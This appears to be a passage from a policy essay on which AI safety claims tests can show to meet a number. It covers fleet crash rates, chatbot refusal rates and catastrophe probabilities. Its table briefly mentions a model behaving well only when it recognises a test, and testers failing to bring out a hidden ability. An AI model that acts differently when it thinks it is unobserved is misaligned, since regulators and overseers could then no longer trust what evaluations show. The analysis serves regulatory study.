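A numerical standard can work when people agree on what counts as a failure, the trials resemble real use, the limit on failures is loose enough to check with a feasible number of trials, and the system stays much the same after testing. On that basis, regulators could treat some common claims as follows.

| Claim | Can tests show that it meets a number? |
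|---|---|
| A driverless fleet has fewer serious crashes than human drivers on certain streets | Yes, after a limited release |
| The same fleet causes fewer deaths | Not yet, by Waymo's own account |
| A medical AI makes fewer errors than doctors on the scans a hospital normally sees | Yes, if the scans are representative |
| A chatbot refuses 99 percent of a defined set of requests | Yes, but only for requests like those in the set |
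| A model has a particular dangerous ability | One clear demonstration is enough |
| A model lacks that ability | No, because the testers may have failed to bring it out |
| A model will behave well when it thinks nobody is testing it | No, if it may recognise the tests |
| The chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000 | No |

Developers can still argue for claims that tests cannot settle by making a safety case, which can combine test results with evidence about a model's training, its internal workings and the safeguards around it. Conservative Bayesian inference can turn some of this evidence into a number, but assessors must first agree on how much confidence the evidence other than test results deserves. A figure such as 1 in 100,000 would then mostly reflect their judgement, and a law that treated it as a measurement would be misleading.

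The law can still set numerical requirements for the tests behind such an argument. It could require a test to catch all 300 of a set of deliberately dangerous models built by several independent teams, or specify how much effort testers must put into bringing out a dangerous ability. Developers could plan for these requirements and outsiders could check whether they were met, but meeting them would not show how likely a catastrophe was.
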